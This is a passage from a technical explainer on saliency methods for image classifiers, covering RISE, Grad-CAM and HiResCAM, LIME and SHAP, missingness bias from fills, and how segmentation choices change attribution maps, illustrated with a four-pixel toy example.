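For real images, RISE doesn't mask pixels independently. That would allow far too many masks, and scattered single-pixel changes can make a classifier's score jump. Instead, it works as follows:

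1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keep each cell with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels.
3. Cut out a 224-by-224 area at a random offset and multiply the image by it.
4. Record the probability of the target class, and repeat with a new mask.

If $p$ is the probability of keeping a cell, the map is then a weighted sum of the $N$ masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(\lambda)\, f(I \odot M_i)$$

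*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this matches the definition exactly only when the masks keep or hide each pixel completely, whereas the enlarged masks also partly dim some pixels. The random offsets give neighbouring pixels slightly different values, which makes the map look detailed, but each cell still covers 32 by 32 pixels.

A 7-by-7 grid has about 560 trillion possible masks, so RISE can only sample them. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found background noise in some maps. In the four-pixel example, a pixel's average is typically off by about 0.7 with 32 masks and by about 0.06 with 4,000. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, compared maps made from independent sets of masks. The maps' average correlation was 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered few cases, but it suggests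 checking any RISE map by making it twice with different masks and ignoring whatever changes.

The extra runs seem to help. On ResNet-50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the sliding window and 0.68 for Grad-CAM. RISE also remains useful as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that if a method with access to a network's internals can't beat RISE, that access has not improved faithfulness.

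Other methods search for one good mask instead of averaging thousands of random ones. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) traces this idea to Fong and Vedaldi's "meaningful perturbation" of 2017, which looks for a small region whose removal or blurring lowers the score. Two recent methods look for the content that is enough by itself. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does this for vision transformers, and *Med-CAM* (2026) finds a minimal area of a medical image that preserves the classifier's diagnosis. In the four-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 are enough to keep the score at 3 or above, so such a mask would be (1, 1, 0, 0). It leaves out pixel 3, which supports the class but isn't needed, and it cannot show that pixel 4 opposes the class.

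### The unnatural images that hiding creates

A photo with a grey square or black patches on it is unlike anything in most classifiers' training data, so when the score falls, the cause may be the missing content or the patch itself.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how serious this is by blacking out 16-by-16 patches of photos. A ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", whatever the photo showed. With a quarter of the image black, most predictions had little to do with the original class. They changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first, so the loss of relevant content can't be the main reason for the change.

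This is a bigger worry for RISE, which hides about half the image each time, than for a single sliding window. The soft edges of RISE's masks may produce fewer puzzle-like patterns, but Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that any way of removing pixels can introduce false evidence. For instance, an oval piece of a photo on a plain background might look like a balloon.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that fills the hidden region with random pixel values instead of grey. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that a ResNet confidently assigns a class to some of the standard fills, so those fills are not neutral.

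A generative model can instead fill the gap with plausible content, as *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) proposes for wildlife images. The result looks natural, but the model may put back what the test was meant to remove. *Back to the Baseline* gives an example where one attribution method picked pixels at random and another picked them in a structured way. The generative model rebuilt the same content in both cases, so the two methods got identical deletion scores. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a cleaner solution for edited photos, which is to fill the region with the matching pixels of the original, but most photos have no such counterpart.

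Vision transformers offer a better solution because nothing has to replace a hidden patch. They turn each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token, and they can run with some tokens left out. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a transformer usually kept its prediction even after losing large parts of the image this way. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a version of RISE that samples tokens instead of pixels. For convolutional networks, Jain and colleagues reduced the bias by retraining on images with half the patches blacked out, but a map made that way explains the retrained network, not the original.

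### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works without altering the image. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps or channels, each responding to a certain kind of pattern. In the last such layer, the patterns are complex enough to include parts of objects, and the grids still keep the photo's rough layout. Selvaraju and colleagues combine these grids into one map.

The first step is to compute the gradient of the target class's logit $S_c$ with respect to every cell $q$ of every feature map $A^k$. Averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of a feature map gives that map a single weight $w_k$:

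$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_q}$$

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photo. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while the hiding methods take hundreds or thousands of runs.

An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), uses weights from the network's final layer where Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients. CAM works only for networks that average each feature map just before that layer. On those networks, the two methods give the same map apart from a constant factor.

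Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The average rank correlation was 0.254, higher than for the existing methods they tried. This correlation is still weak, so Grad-CAM probably ranks many regions differently from occlusion, the standard used in this test.

### What the averaging and the ReLU discard

The four-pixel classifier has no convolutional layer, but we can treat its row of pixels as a feature map with a single channel. The slopes (4, 4, 2, −3) average 1.75, so Grad-CAM gives (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75). Pixel 4 gets as much credit as the others, although it lowers the score.

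Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own slope before adding up the channels:

$$\sum_k A^k \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}$$

For the four-pixel image this gives (4, 4, 2, −3), which becomes (4, 4, 2, 0) after the ReLU. The 4 points that pixels 1 and 2 share are still counted twice, but pixel 4 no longer appears to support the class. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, marks the locations that raise the class score in any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, and its maps were often bigger and rounder than the network's calculations justified. The two methods produce the same maps on networks suited to CAM, including ResNet-50,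 so the choice between them matters mainly for other designs.

The ReLU removes a different kind of information, the evidence against the class. In the map (4, 4, 2, 0), pixel 4 has a zero because it opposed the class, but a pixel with no effect would also have a zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the photo. Without it, the error rate for locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. The ReLU is therefore useful for finding objects, but a reader who wants to know why a score is low needs the negative cells. Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers some of them, and the map then marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

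### Displayed and true resolution

In ResNet-50 and many other networks, the last feature maps measure 7 by 7 cells. To cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels, software has to stretch each cell over 224 / 7 = 32 pixels in each direction, or 1,024 pixels in all. The enlarged map displays 50,176 values, all derived from the 49 that the network produced.

The smooth edges come from the stretching. Suppose one cell has the value 1, its right-hand neighbour has 0, and their centres are 32 pixels apart in the enlarged map. Bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest cells and gives closer ones more weight, lowers the value by 1/32 per pixel from the first centre to the second. A viewer sees a soft boundary, perhaps along the outline of a dog, but the network provided only the two values, which don't show where between the centres the evidence stops.

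Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, compare this with nearest-neighbour enlargement, which gives every pixel the value of its closest cell and leaves visible blocks. They note that most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear interpolation by default and that the choice can bias how precise people think a map is. The blocky version is uglier but shows the resolution more accurately. The blocks are still approximate, because a cell in a late layer also draws on pixels outside its own 32-by-32 square.

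Coarse maps can still do well in tests of locating objects. Nishankar and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's highest value often lands on a large central object, which counts as a success even though the map doesn't trace the object's shape. Thin or small objects are harder to locate. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM missed some bicycles and suggested that a 14-by-14 grid was too coarse for them.

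*MalariAI* (2026) reports an extreme case with 64-by-64-pixel crops of blood cells, where the last layer had only about 2 by 2 positions. Maps made from that layer with the variant Grad-CAM++ marked the cell no better than chance. An earlier layer with 4 by 4 positions did better, but another layer of the same size, one block earlier, did not. Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to simpler patterns, so using one does not reliably fix the problem.

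### Coarse maps from vision transformers

A vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224 image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. To apply Grad-CAM, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) takes the final layer's tokens, discards the one that doesn't represent a patch, and arranges the other 196 in a grid. The software then treats this grid as a feature map and enlarges it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) computes its relevance scores differently but enlarges the same kind of grid at the end.

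Some transformers gradually merge patches and finish with a 7 by 7 grid of positions, like a ResNet. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that even in pixel-level gradient maps, values were often nearly uniform inside each patch.

The grid can also come from several places in a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists candidates including patch tokens and attention maps, which hold different kinds of information. Two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore show different things, so a paper that uses one should specify the layer and quantity it came from.

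### Recent variants of Grad-CAM

Much recent work changes how the feature maps are weighted or tries to recover finer detail. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) introduce ADAPT-CAM, which sets its parameters separately for each image and gives less weight to channels whose gradients change quickly. They tested it on 500 photos. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

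| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ViT-B/16 | Deletion, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.093 | 0.628 | 0.585 |
| Score-CAM | 0.523 | 0.116 | 0.642 | 0.580 |
| RISE | not tested | not tested | 0.734 | 0.484 |
| ADAPT-CAM | 0.530 | 0.084 | 0.754 | 0.352 |

Score-CAM combines the two approaches in this section. It masks the photo with each feature map, then weights that map by how the masking affects the class's probability.

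On ResNet-50, the differences in insertion are small, with standard errors of about 0.013. ADAPT-CAM has a much larger lead over Grad-CAM on "average drop" (19% against 54%), which is the average fall in the class's probability when the classifier receives only the highlighted parts of the photo. But a map that highlighted the entire photo would have a drop of zero, so this measure favours maps that highlight more of the photo. On the transformer, RISE clearly beats Grad-CAM, and ADAPT-CAM has a large lead in deletion. ADAPT-CAM's final map is still a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps, so its true resolution is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

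Winsor-CAM combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers to improve resolution, and caps the weight of dominant layers. On one network, the overlap between map and object rose from 39.0% to 46.8%. However, Wall and colleagues chose the best cap for each image by checking the result against the object's true outline, which a user with a new photo can't do. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also combines layers and shows compact maps for objects that fill less than a fifth of the photo and so cover few cells of a coarse grid. For small animals in aerial images, *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which both keep each cell's gradient instead of averaging the gradients.

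*JAFAR* (2025) uses a trained model, guided by the photo's content, to enlarge a transformer's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing Grad-CAM. The maps are noticeably sharper than those from ordinary enlargement. But the added detail comes from the enlarging model and the photo, so a crisp edge around a bird may show where the bird ends without showing which of its pixels the classifier used.

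## Scoring segments with LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP both start with an image divided into segments. They run the classifier on many copies of the image with some segments hidden, then fit a linear formula to the scores. They differ mainly in how they weight each copy in the fit.

### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe each copy of the image by a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every visible segment and a 0 for every hidden one. The method has five steps:

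1. Draw many random lists.
2. For each list, make a copy of the image with a fill colour in place of the hidden segments.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the score of the target class.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi$, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original image.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model $g$ to the scores.

The surrogate has one coefficient $\beta_j$ per segment, and the fit minimises the weighted squared error over the copies:

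$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j, \qquad \min_\beta \sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of segment $j$.

Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden segments and kept only the ten most useful ones in the surrogate. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the usual software instead fills each hidden segment with that segment's average colour, makes 1,000 copies and keeps all the segments. It also uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly towards zero.

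Most of the copies are not close to the original, despite the "local" in LIME's name. The software hides each segment with probability one half, so with 100 segments about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 hidden. With the default weights, a copy with 40 hidden segments counts only about twice as much as one with 60. A LIME map of a photo therefore mostly describes how the classifier responds to versions of the photo with about half their segments hidden.

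The four-pixel example is small enough to try every copy. With the segments {1, 2} and {3, 4} and a black fill, there are four:

| Visible segments | Copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| {3, 4} | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The formula $g = 4z_1 - z_2$ matches all four scores exactly, so the weights make no difference. The segments get 4 and −1, and the map is (4, 4, −1, −1).

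### Cancellation inside a segment

Pixel 3 raises the score by 2, but the map marks it as opposing the class because it shares a segment with pixel 4, which lowers the score by 3. The segment's value is the sum of the two effects, −1. Taking more samples would not correct the map, because LIME never hides pixel 3 without pixel 4.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the same thing happens for any linear classifier. If $\lambda_u$ is the classifier's weight for pixel $u$, $x_u$ the pixel's value and $\bar{x}_u$ the fill, the coefficient of segment $J_j$ settles on

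$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

A segment with strong evidence both for and against a class can get a value near zero, just like a patch of empty sky. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that automatic segmentation works badly when the image is noisy or one object partly covers another. In such images, a segment could easily contain parts of two objects with opposite effects.

Large segments can also hide small but decisive details. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) explained a classifier that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Many pages in its dataset carry an identification code that reveals the type, and earlier research had found that classifiers rely on these codes. When the segments were boxes drawn around pieces of text, the code ranked as the most important segment on 15 of 60 pages. With ordinary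 colour-based segments, it ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

Telnoff and colleagues explain that the code merges with the background, which dilutes its importance. That may not be the whole explanation, because in the formula above, neutral background adds zero to the sum and would leave the code's value intact. The code could also lose rank because the segment contains opposing evidence, the code is split between segments, or the surrogate fits badly.

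### Shapley values

Cancellation affects SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in the same way, since it also treats a segment as a single unit. What SHAP adds is a rule for dividing an effect that several segments produce together. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the segments in the set $S$ are visible, and let $M$ be the number of segments. The Shapley value of segment $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

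The bracket is the change in score when segment $j$ is added to the segments in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the segments in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

Of the two segments above, {1, 2} adds 4 whether it comes first (from 0 to 4) or second (from −1 to 3). The segment {3, 4} adds −1 either way, so SHAP and LIME agree. Order matters if each pixel is its own segment. Pixel 1 then adds 4 in the half of the orders where pixel 2 is already visible and 0 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 2. The full map is (2, 2, 2, −3), the same as integrated gradients from a black baseline.

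Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values because these values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The first is completeness, the adding-up property that integrated gradients also has. The second is that a part missing from the input must get an attribution of zero. The third is that a part's attribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible.

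This result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it holds only once someone has chosen the segments and decided what "hidden" means. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partly hidden input as an average over everything the hidden parts might contain, given the visible ones. To replace that average with a single fill, they assume that the parts are independent and that the model is linear. But a deep network is not linear, and the parts of a photo are not independent, since half of a dog's face, for example, can be used to predict much of the other half.

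### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights are right. Kernel SHAP gives a copy with $|z|$ visible segments the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

Kernel SHAP's weight is infinite when all or none of the segments are visible, which forces the surrogate to match those two scores exactly. With four segments, the weight is 1/4 for one or three visible segments and 1/8 for two. A copy with one visible segment therefore gets as much weight as a copy with one hidden segment, although the first is mostly fill and doesn't look like a photo. LIME's weights instead keep falling as more segments are hidden.

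The weights affect the result whenever segments interact. The table shows the regression results for the four-pixel image when each pixel is a segment.

| Weights | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original and copies with one hidden pixel | 4 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| LIME's default | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 4.6 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

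The top row shows ordinary occlusion, which counts the joint effect of pixels 1 and 2 twice. LIME's default weights count part of it twice. LIME's surrogate predicts a score of about 2.6 for the original image, but the true score is 3. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by judgement and can break the rule that the attributions add up. But LIME's values are closer to occlusion, so a user who wants to know what happens when one small part of the image disappears might reasonably prefer them.

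Computing exact Shapley values requires the classifier's score for every combination of segments. That takes about a million runs for 20 segments. With 50 segments, it takes $2^{50}$ runs, or about 1.1 quadrillion, which would last some 36,000 years at 1,000 runs per second. Software therefore scores only a sample of the combinations.

Even sampled Shapley values can be slow to compute. *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) reports 7 to 36 seconds per image, depending on the network and the segments. CorrSHAP, a shortcut that tries only combinations of segments with correlated pixel content, took under a second in its fastest version. Its insertion scores stayed within 1.4 points (out of 100) of the slower method's, but it may miss interactions inside the classifier between segments that look unrelated.

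Hasić also describes a method that doesn't use a surrogate. It adds each segment alone to an empty image, removes it alone from the full image, and sums the two changes in score. For pixel 1 the changes are 0 and 4, and their average, 2, is the Shapley value. The average always equals the Shapley value when no more than two segments interact at a time. The method took 1.6 seconds per image, while an earlier one based on Shapley values took 60.

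### What LIME's values settle on

As the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values, and Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what these are. If all copies count equally, the value of segment $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

Each segment is visible half the time, so this equals the average score with the segment visible minus the average score with it hidden. In the four-pixel example, this gives (2, 2, 2, −3), the "difference" row of the table for RISE.

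Garreau and Mardaoui then tested the formula on a simple detector, which outputs 1 if all the pixels in a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill and the whole shape inside one segment, LIME correctly gives that segment 1 and all the others 0. If the shape is spread over $p$ segments and the copies have about equal weight, each of those segments gets roughly $1/2^{p-1}$. With two segments, each gets about a half, even if only a sliver of the shape falls in one of them.

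The values shrink quickly as the number of segments grows. A shape cut into five segments gets 1/16 for each, or 5/16 in total, because only one random copy in 32 shows all five at once. Shapley values would be 1/5 each and add up to 1. Garreau and Mardaoui consider LIME's even split sensible, and it is sensible for ranking these five segments. But an object that the classifier recognises only as a whole can look less important than a small detail that fits in one segment.

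The same analysis connects LIME to integrated gradients. Suppose a linear function, with each pixel's average slope on the path from the fill to the image as its weight, approximates the network. Putting those slopes into the formula for linear classifiers gives

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} \mathrm{IG}_u(x)$$

so a segment's LIME value is roughly the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. In the four-pixel example this is exact: (2, 2, 2, −3) adds up to 4 and −1.

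For real networks, LIME and summed integrated gradients agree less when the network is more complicated. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest segments from each method on 1,000 images, using an overlap measure that is 1 for identical sets and about 0.05 for a random choice. On small images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On full-sized photos, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, so the methods shared roughly half of their top five. The segments' values also often differed a lot. Summed integrated gradients took only 20 gradient computations, compared with 1,000 runs of the network for LIME, but the two methods agree too little here to treat one as a faster way of computing the other's explanation.

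### What the surrogate's fit reveals

A linear surrogate can fit a network poorly. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and a value near 0 means the surrogate reproduces almost none of the variation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the image, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

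In the four-pixel example with one pixel per segment, $R^2$ is 0.84 when all copies count equally. The other 16% of the variance comes from the product $4x_1x_2$, which no sum of separate pixel effects can reproduce. With the segments {1, 2} and {3, 4}, $R^2$ is 1 because both pixels of the product are in the same segment. This map still gives pixel 3 the wrong sign. A perfect fit shows that the effects of the segments add up, but not how the pixels within each segment contribute.

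Telnoff and colleagues measured the fit on scanned pages and how well segment rankings agreed between repeated runs (1 means identical rankings).

| Segments | $R^2$ | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (colour-based, LIME's default) | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| SLIC (colour-based) | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Grid of 4 × 4 cells | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Text boxes | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid between them | 0.29 | 0.62 |

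Even the best surrogates here leave more than 40% of the variation unexplained. SLIC has the worst fit but a fairly repeatable ranking, so getting the same map twice does not prove that the surrogate imitates the classifier well.

A high $R^2$ can also be misleading, because the standard check, described by Bodria and colleagues, compares the surrogate with the classifier on the same copies used to fit the surrogate. Having more segments makes it easier for the surrogate to fit chance variation in those copies. With 200 segments and 200 copies, it could match every score perfectly and still predict the score of a new copy badly, so it is safer to measure the fit on fresh copies.

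### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same image usually give different values. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling as the main source of LIME's instability. If all copies count equally, the typical error of a coefficient is about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, assumed to be much larger than the number of segments, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. With one pixel per segment, $\sigma$ is 1 in the four-pixel example, so the values are off by about 0.2 with 100 copies and 0.06 with 1,000. With the two larger segments $\sigma$ is 0, and every run gives 4 and −1 once it has seen enough different combinations. The noise therefore comes from the part of the classifier's behaviour that the surrogate can't fit, and halving it takes four times as many copies.

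Adding segments makes the problem worse, because each one usually has a smaller effect and is harder to distinguish from the noise. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that agreement between runs rose with more copies, but more slowly when there were more segments. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the values settle with enough copies, but the number their guarantee requires grows with the seventh power of the number of segments, so it is no use for choosing $n$.

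Bansal and colleagues found that LIME maps of photos often changed with the random seed, the number that determines which copies the software draws. Robust classifiers have much cleaner plain gradient maps, but their LIME maps were not consistently more stable. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these classifiers learned to resist small changes to pixels but not the loss of whole segments.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, report much better agreement than the documents study. Over ten runs on each of 100 photos, the rankings of the top ten segments had an average agreement of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they ranked only the top ten, while Telnoff and colleagues ranked all segments, including many with values near zero whose order is mostly random. The higher figure is more relevant to a reader who looks only at the brightest few segments of a photo.

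The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions as a way to get consistent results. This makes the map reproducible but no more accurate, since another seed would still give a different map. *S-LIME* (2021) instead keeps adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the result is stable. That takes time, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that running the classifier already takes up most of LIME's running time, so users in a hurry tend to use fewer copies, which makes the map less stable. BayLIME combines the results from the copies with prior knowledge about which segments matter. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) lists further variants, including GLIME, which draws its copies closer to the original image, and SLICE, which discards segments with spurious effects.

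### The fill colour

More copies reduce the noise but not the errors that come from the fill. The four-pixel image shows how much the fill can matter:

| Fill for hidden segments | Segment {1, 2} | Segment {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4 | −1 |
| Mid-grey | 3 | −0.5 |
| The segment's average colour | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the default in LIME's software. Both segments are plain white, so hiding them with their average colour changes nothing. Any segment of a single colour has this problem, however much the classifier depends on it.

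Jain and colleagues, whose experiments with blacked-out patches produced false "crossword puzzle" predictions, also tested how the fill colour affects LIME maps. Using square patches as segments, they made maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours, averaging the results over 10,000 photos. For a ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random ones. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, because they estimated 196 values from 1,000 copies of each photo, but the disagreement is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a map made with a single colour.

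They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet-50, the network's own LIME map did no better than a random map or one made for a different network. On a vision transformer that dropped the hidden patches, its own map did best. The transformer's maps were also identical for all eight colours, but only because dropping a patch involves no colour.

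A transformer can still be biased if the software paints over patches instead of dropping them. Jain and colleagues found less bias in a transformer with blacked-out patches than in the ResNet, but more than in a transformer with dropped patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a transformer to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out parts of a scan, its predictions shifted towards "healthy" even if the tumour was still visible. LIME or SHAP could then score a harmless piece of tissue as evidence for "tumour", just because covering it shifted the prediction towards "healthy".

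### Better fills and corrected scores

Choosing the fill colour more carefully does not always help. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills, such as black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of neighbouring segments, on a photo that the classifier labelled "band-aid". None of the eight maps ranked the band-aid first, although the plain gradient map suggested that it mattered. Lindl and colleagues say such failures can occur because the fill resembles what it replaces, or because the outline of the hidden segment reveals what was there.

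In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) proposed LIME-G, which fills the gaps with generated content. Lindl and colleagues used a newer generative model in their version, LILI. They noticed that this model could rebuild a hidden object from a few leftover pixels at its edge. In one photo, it put back three rose hips that LIME was supposed to remove. LILI therefore hides a few extra pixels around each segment.

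LILI did rank the band-aid first. Its copies also looked far more like real photos, scoring 6.7 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 30.5 for LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G. However, a model that perfectly restored every hidden object would score very well on that measure and make the explanation worthless. The explanations improved less than the images did. On a measure where lower is better, LILI's best setting averaged −1.82 and LIME averaged −1.63, a difference of 0.19, while the middle half of LIME's results spanned 1.1. LILI's rankings were slightly less stable than LIME's, partly because the content it generates for one segment depends on which others are hidden. It also took about 12 seconds per image, compared with 4 for LIME.

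Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's scores instead of changing the fill. Their method, MCal, adds a small linear layer after the classifier's logits, $R(s) = Ws + b$, where $s$ is the list of logits. They train this layer so that a partly hidden image gets the same label that the original classifier gives the full image. With MCal, LIME and SHAP did better on the brain scans at finding segments that were enough alone to preserve the prediction. The method takes little compute and needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when the classifier can't be retrained.

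The training target is questionable, though. A copy of the image keeps the label "tumour" during training even if the hidden part contains the tumour. The added layer receives only the logits, so it can't distinguish such a copy from one that hides healthy tissue, and some of the loss of confidence it corrects may be justified. As with retraining, the map also describes the altered classifier, not the original.

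## How the choice of segments changes the map

Grouping the four pixels differently changes their map, although the classifier stays the same. With the segments {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the map was (4, 4, −1, −1). Now take {1, 3} and {2, 4}, again with a black fill. (Real software would not join pixels that don't touch, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Visible segments | Copy | Score |
|---|---|---|
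| None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| {2, 4} | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −3 |
| Both | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |

If all copies count equally, the linear surrogate again gives the first segment 4 and the second −1, and the Shapley values are the same. But the map is now (4, −1, 4, −1), so pixel 2 turns from red to blue and pixel 3 from blue to red. $R^2$ falls from 1 to about 0.81 because pixels 1 and 2 are now in different segments.

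The remaining pairing, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, gives (−1, 4, 4, −1). The pixels' own Shapley values are (2, 2, 2, −3), so whichever segment contains pixel 4 gets 2 − 3 = −1, and the other gets 2 + 2 = 4. The pixel paired with pixel 4 is therefore always blue, although only pixel 4 counts against the class.

### How software draws the segments

The simplest partition is a regular grid, which does not depend on the content of the image. Most other methods are designed to keep pixels of similar colour together.

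SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. "Closest" combines colour and position, in a formula given by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*:

$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance in pixels, and $w_s$ is the initial spacing of the centres, which is about 22 pixels for 100 segments on a 224-by-224 image. The user sets $w_c$, often to 10. Raising it makes colour matter less, so the segments become compact and nearly square and follow colour edges less closely.

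Quickshift also compares pixels by colour and position. It estimates how many similar pixels surround each one, then links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser neighbourhood. It then cuts all links longer than a set maximum, and the groups of pixels that remain connected become the segments. The user controls the maximum length but not the number of segments.

Felzenszwalb's method treats the image as a graph that connects neighbouring pixels. It goes through the connections from the smallest colour difference to the largest, and merges two groups of pixels if the difference between them is small compared with the variation inside them. A smooth sky can become one large segment, while an area with sharp colour changes stays divided into many.

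Segment Anything (SAM) is a neural network trained on a very large set of images to outline objects. Given a grid of points, it proposes outlines for whatever it finds there. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these outlines often overlap and don't form a partition. For instance, a car and its door may each have an outline, so LIME or SHAP needs an extra step to assign the door's pixels to one segment.

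All of these methods draw the segments without consulting the classifier. Whether the segments match what the classifier uses is partly luck.

### A test on scanned documents

Methods that group pixels by colour suit photographs, where objects often differ in colour from their surroundings, but a scanned page is mostly black marks on white paper. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scans in 16 categories, then ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. They changed only the segments and kept LIME's settings and black fill the same.

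The number of segments seems to explain much of the difference in stability between segmentation methods. In the earlier table, repeated runs agreed best with a 4 by 4 grid (0.98), which has only 16 segments, and worst with Quickshift (0.43). When Telnoff and colleagues drew boxes around the text and divided the space between the boxes into more and more cells, agreement fell from 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid. They credit the better results to segments that match the structure of a document, but a plain grid ignores that structure.

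They also ran insertion and deletion tests. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

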